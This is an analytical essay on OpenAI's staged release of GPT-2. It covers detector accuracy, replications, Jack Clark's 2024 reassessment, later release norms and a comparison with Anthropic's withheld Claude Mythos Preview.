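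In August, OpenAI wrote that a detector would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use. Suppose a website receives 10,000 articles, of which 100 are synthetic, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 95 of the synthetic articles but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so only 16% of the flagged articles would be synthetic. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 110 articles, and about 91% of them would be synthetic. OpenAI's tests used equal numbers of human and synthetic texts, so 95% accuracy looks better in them than it would on a real website.

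Even a weak detector can help if it rarely raises false alarms. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover's built-in detector missed most text from their fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. They argued that if it flagged even one or two percent of an account's posts, experts would have reason to suspect a machine.

OpenAI recommended combining detectors with human judgment and metadata, such as how many accounts share an IP address. Delip Rao had pointed out in February that spam filters already use such signals. In one study that Solaiman and colleagues cited, a tool that highlights unexpected words raised untrained readers' accuracy at detecting generated text from 54% to 72%.

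### Replications and the August reactions

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible.

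Howard had predicted a delay of at least a couple of months. It lasted about six, partly because groups that could have ended it sooner chose not to. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats this kind of coordination as something staged release depends on. OpenAI had little control over this coordination. Solaiman and colleagues reported that they were largely unable to find out how far other groups' replications had got, so OpenAI was choosing release dates without knowing how much time it was gaining.

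Once the Brown model was online, withholding OpenAI's version protected people much less. In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the model anyway. Yet OpenAI had kept the full model back for more than two months after the Brown release. Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI explained that it had kept to its plan in order to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. The partners used some of that time to finish their studies, but by the autumn the delay was useful mainly as an experiment in how to publish.

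Clark had already told a reporter something similar about GPT-2. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he argued that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating its own. This argument differs from the February one about spam and fake news, and replication does not weaken it.

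Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, made a similar distinction in the same article. She thought staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the work was easy to replicate, but might set a precedent for later projects. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the attempt to design a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had helped make Grover and also released it in stages, so he was objecting to the publicity more than to the method.

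Cohen was more critical, telling MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own text. OpenAI's RoBERTa results in November weakened that argument. Huyen's judgment fits the evidence better, since OpenAI could not show from its monitoring that the delay had prevented any particular abuse.

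### What the reports and the newsletter each covered

Clark's most relevant comparison on misuse came in issue 154 of Import AI, where he covered DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew the app after an outcry but published the code within days, arguing that keeping it private was pointless because so many copies existed. Clark warned that the norms of AI publication made such programs easy to build, and that carelessness could enable more of them.

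Solaiman and colleagues used much the same reasoning about copies of GPT-2 in November. The cases differ in important ways, since GPT-2 had many harmless uses and OpenAI had spent nine months looking for harmful ones. But DeepNude shows how quickly a programmer with modest resources can do harm, and OpenAI had just concluded that such programmers were not an immediate threat with text.

The report and the newsletter agree most closely on detection. In February, Clark doubted that a contest between generators and detectors would ever stabilize. The report calls it a "cat and mouse game" and predicts that detectors relying only on the text will eventually fail, as synthetic writing becomes indistinguishable from human writing. The report also includes detection figures, which Clark's items on GPT-2 from February to August did not.

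Only the reports discuss bias in GPT-2, though Clark cared about the subject. In issue 160, for example, he welcomed a dataset of handwritten numerals in Kannada, an Indian language, because he expected AI to favour the world's dominant languages and cultures. OpenAI, his employer, had found the same problem in GPT-2 with a Bangla test, but he did not mention it when he announced the August report in issue 161.

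Both the reports and the newsletter favoured coordination between laboratories. In issue 155 van der Merwe summarised a paper on why competing companies may invest too little in safety, and how trust and shared benefits could make cooperation rational. The corresponding author was Amanda Askell of OpenAI, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 report. OpenAI discussed the practical difficulties more frankly in its reports. In August it complained that it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation about unreleased work, while Clark's item that month did not mention such difficulties.

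Clark had written about the publicity mostly in terms of his own days on Twitter. The November report lists talks, a podcast and meetings, but does not review the decision to brief journalists before most researchers. According to the report, OpenAI believed that media attention after the announcement had prompted people on the forums it monitored to discuss misusing GPT-2. If so, the publicity meant to warn society also gave some would-be abusers the idea, though they apparently did not act on it.

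Clark helped write both the newsletter and the reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The partners were not fully independent either. Researchers from Cornell and Middlebury co-wrote the November report and relied on OpenAI for access to the unreleased models. Kreps and McCain had taken part in the process they later described approvingly, writing that OpenAI had delayed the full model to monitor its use and put safeguards in place.

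The doubts about detection have better outside support. Researchers at Facebook tested detectors on text from other language models and reached 93.8% accuracy in one setting, but performance dropped significantly when the fake text came from a model trained on different data. These experiments support OpenAI's doubts about relying on detectors, and Clark's in February, much more strongly than Clark's agreement with his own employer does.

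## Clark's reassessment in 2024 and the later use of the precedent

Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. Clark (2024) looked back at GPT-2 in an essay in *Import AI 375*, published on 3 June 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had foreseen the right kinds of misuse but had misjudged when they would come and how much they would matter.

Clark also explained why GPT-2 had alarmed the people who made it. OpenAI had begun research on what it later called scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers make them larger. When its staff looked at GPT-2, they also saw the stronger models that would follow. Brundage had conceded in 2019 that OpenAI's warning did not clearly separate GPT-2 from those later models, and Clark's account suggests that the staff did not always separate them in their own thinking either. Clark worried that the model's novelty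 had clouded their understanding of it.

### What came true, and when

Clark reviewed the misuses OpenAI had listed in February 2019 and found that people had since committed all of them, though mostly with much better models released years later. He thought the internet "still has integrity". The most disruptive use of language models was probably the mass production of low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

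He blamed part of the error on a failure of imagination. OpenAI's staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but very few organisations have that much skill and money. Misuse grew when anyone could use a model through a simple website such as ChatGPT, as the report he co-wrote in November 2019 had predicted. Similarly, OpenAI wrote in *Language model safety and misuse*, which drew on two years of giving outsiders access to its later models, that misuse often took different forms from those it had "feared most".

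Clark also thought OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings. For example, it had warned that GPT-2 could help people impersonate others online, but had not tested this. He made an exception for a study that compared synthetic news articles with real ones. He apparently meant the Cornell surveys, which began five months after the announcement, so they could inform the later releases but not the February decision.

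### Whether withholding the model backfired

Clark now suspected that the slow release had encouraged other groups to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. He named Grover, Salesforce's CTRL and Brown University's OpenGPT-2. He thought fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it.

The evidence for this is mixed. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Connor Leahy announced his replication in defiance of OpenAI but then decided to keep it private. Grover's makers were partly following OpenAI's example. The number of replications is also a poor measure of harm, because an immediate release would have made replication unnecessary and reached the public at least as early as any replication could. Clark's argument works better as a warning about lost goodwill.

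Clark also argued from the falling cost of training. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost $50,000 to train and doubled it to be safe. He reckoned that by 2024 the same job cost about $250, or $500 with the same doubling. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of that class at only about $20. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. This argument defeats any plan to keep such models scarce for long, so it does more damage to laws that are supposed to last than to OpenAI's staged release, which was intended to gain only a limited delay.

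### "A little goes a long way"

The essay is mainly about policy. Clark compared people who forecast AI risks to an investor who is right about the market but goes bankrupt before it turns. A government that acts on such a forecast imposes burdens immediately, while the benefits depend on when the forecast comes true, which nobody can predict. He therefore preferred to argue for a few measures that would be good in any future, an approach he summed up as "a little goes a long way". His main example was government monitoring of what AI systems can do and how they affect society. OpenAI had recommended this when it announced GPT-2, and Clark had kept promoting it, partly by asking for more money for NIST, the US standards agency.

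He also warned that governments rarely give power back, so the authority they receive today is the least they will have in future, and people should be very careful about granting it. He found himself "increasingly at odds" with proposals to license AI developers, make it more expensive to deploy large open models, or temporarily shut down AI development worldwide. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a caution against new agencies because it seemed to have discouraged the building of reactors. He expected such proposals to provoke resistance, as withholding GPT-2 had.

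Willison pointed out that this warning came from an early supporter of regulating large models. The person who shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, as *GPT2 five years on*, recommended it and reprinted most of the policy passage without disputing it. A few weeks later, in issue 377, Clark explained that he aired his doubts on purpose, in reaction to overconfident statements by people in AI policy. He exempted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff had studied the dangers of AI for decades, so his complaint was evidently more about unearned confidence than about strong views.

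Clark's claim about governments is too sweeping, since Congress abolished the US Civil Aeronautics Board after it had controlled air fares for about four decades. As Brundage had stressed in 2019, publishing a model is also hard to undo. Clark applied the same reasoning to regulators but did not weigh the two irreversible steps against each other.

A measure acceptable in every future may also be too weak for a dangerous one. A government can learn from monitoring that a model is dangerous, but somebody still needs the authority to act. Clark partly conceded this near the end of the essay, where he wrote that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected. He was unsure whether anyone had properly counted the freedom and opportunities that would be lost under such regulation.

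Much of this was new to his readers, because in February 2019 he had not told them that OpenAI was withholding the larger models. Now he described the decision, the accusations against it and his own regrets. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, he had presented staged release in 2019 as a prototype for responsible norms. In 2024 he treated it mainly as a lesson in humility. He still did not discuss OpenAI's choice to brief journalists before most researchers.

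By 2026 Clark sounded more worried about AI itself. In a lecture at Oxford on 20 May, which he reprinted in *Import AI 458*, he said that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could do it "elegantly", but he saw no coordinated global effort to do so. A slowdown is milder than the worldwide shutdown he had resisted in 2024, but his emphasis had shifted from the danger of overreacting to the danger of going too fast. He also predicted that in April 2027 people working with an AI system would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, although he had warned in 2024 that people are bad at predicting when such advances will happen.

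### What became of staged release

GPT-2 started an argument about publication norms that a writer for CSET called the most attention-grabbing discussion of AI governance in 2019. People in policy, unlike many machine learning researchers, mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. The field agreed on no firm rules that year, but the writer still considered the discussion a step in the right direction.

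The Decoder reported that OpenAI's particular method did not catch on. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its newer models through an API, an interface that lets people use a model without having its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Shevlane developed this idea under the name "structured access". Under this arrangement, the developer can monitor what people do with the model and cut off those who abuse it. OpenAI gave up both abilities for each version of GPT-2 when it published the weights.

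Companies also began to test models more thoroughly before release, for instance by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists such tests and staged deployment among today's release norms, and reports that the number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025. It also warns that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. "Staged deployment" now generally means letting a small group of testers use a model before the wider public, whereas in 2019 it meant releasing successively larger versions of GPT-2.

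Some developers still publish weights, and the choice has become more serious as open models have improved. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other companies' open models did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept little from the public.

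In nearly all these cases, the developer decides who may use its model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators manage the levels of access instead. That would answer Clark's 2019 question about who should judge the risks, but it would create the kind of regulatory power he warned against in 2024.

### OpenAI's own second thoughts

In early 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a different reason for the company's earlier caution. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap, so it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" as practice for that moment. It now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", releasing each system and learning from how people use it.

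Brundage, who had left OpenAI, accused it of rewriting history, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said that the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, so the release was already iterative deployment, and that nobody had based it on the idea of a sudden leap. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

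Clark's essay supports Brundage's account of the motive, since Clark remembered that his colleagues were studying how models improved with size and expected a series of successors. It also supports OpenAI's view that the caution was excessive for GPT-2. Brundage's description fits the releases from May 2019 onwards better than it fits the open-ended refusal in February.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the fears looked silly only in hindsight. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he recalled that critics had demanded the full model at once, when nobody knew what it would do. He argued that gradual release let OpenAI test whether the model was harmless while it could still turn it off. He was only partly right, because OpenAI could stop publishing larger versions but could not recall the smaller ones. Mowshowitz added that iterative deployment is good only if a developer uses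 it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI did not meet that standard in 2019, because it set no threshold for stopping.

### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available, citing its large increase in capabilities. Anthropic gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive computer security work, under the name Project Glasswing. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* described Mythos Preview as the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer had delayed its general release for fear of disrupting society. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* made the same comparison.

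The Decoder took the comparison between GPT-2 and Mythos furthest by using Clark's career to connect them, though it did not report that he had made the decision about Mythos. It also attributed the headline phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI itself.

The basic decision was similar, but Anthropic had much better evidence. Its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two. Clark thought OpenAI should have run this kind of experiment in 2019. Scientific American reported that Mythos also succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, although the systems it attacked had almost no defences.

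Anthropic also had a more definite use for the delay than OpenAI, which had mainly wanted time for discussion in February 2019. When Anthropic announced Mythos, 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, and the partners could work on them before attackers got an equally capable model. Neither company expected to stay ahead for long. Within a week of the announcement, Clark said publicly that Mythos would not be the last model of its kind, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). The day before the announcement, he had written in issue 452 of Import AI that an AI that finds flaws for defenders could easily be used for attacks.

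Some commentators doubted that safety was the whole explanation. Understanding AI suggested that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve many customers, since it charged five times as much for Mythos as for its previous best model. It also suggested that Anthropic might want to keep Mythos from competitors. Computing power was not a comparable constraint for GPT-2, because users ran the published weights on their own machines. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that many of his colleagues saw Mythos as "pretty much what was expected". Willison, quoted in The Decoder, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create buzz, but he expected that the caution was justified this time.

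Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, was harsher when Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale in June. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he named Clark and the Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people behind the GPT-2 announcement and accused them of repeating one routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He presented the delay as evidence of good faith.

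Marcus described the order of events correctly, but that order doesn't show whether the motive was publicity or safety, because any temporary delay ends in a release. A better test is what the developer does during the delay. Anthropic had its partners look for flaws to repair, and it added safeguards, which Marcus dismissed as "some guardrails", before the general release. OpenAI used its nine months to study GPT-2 and build detectors, but users could remove any safeguards in the weights it published.
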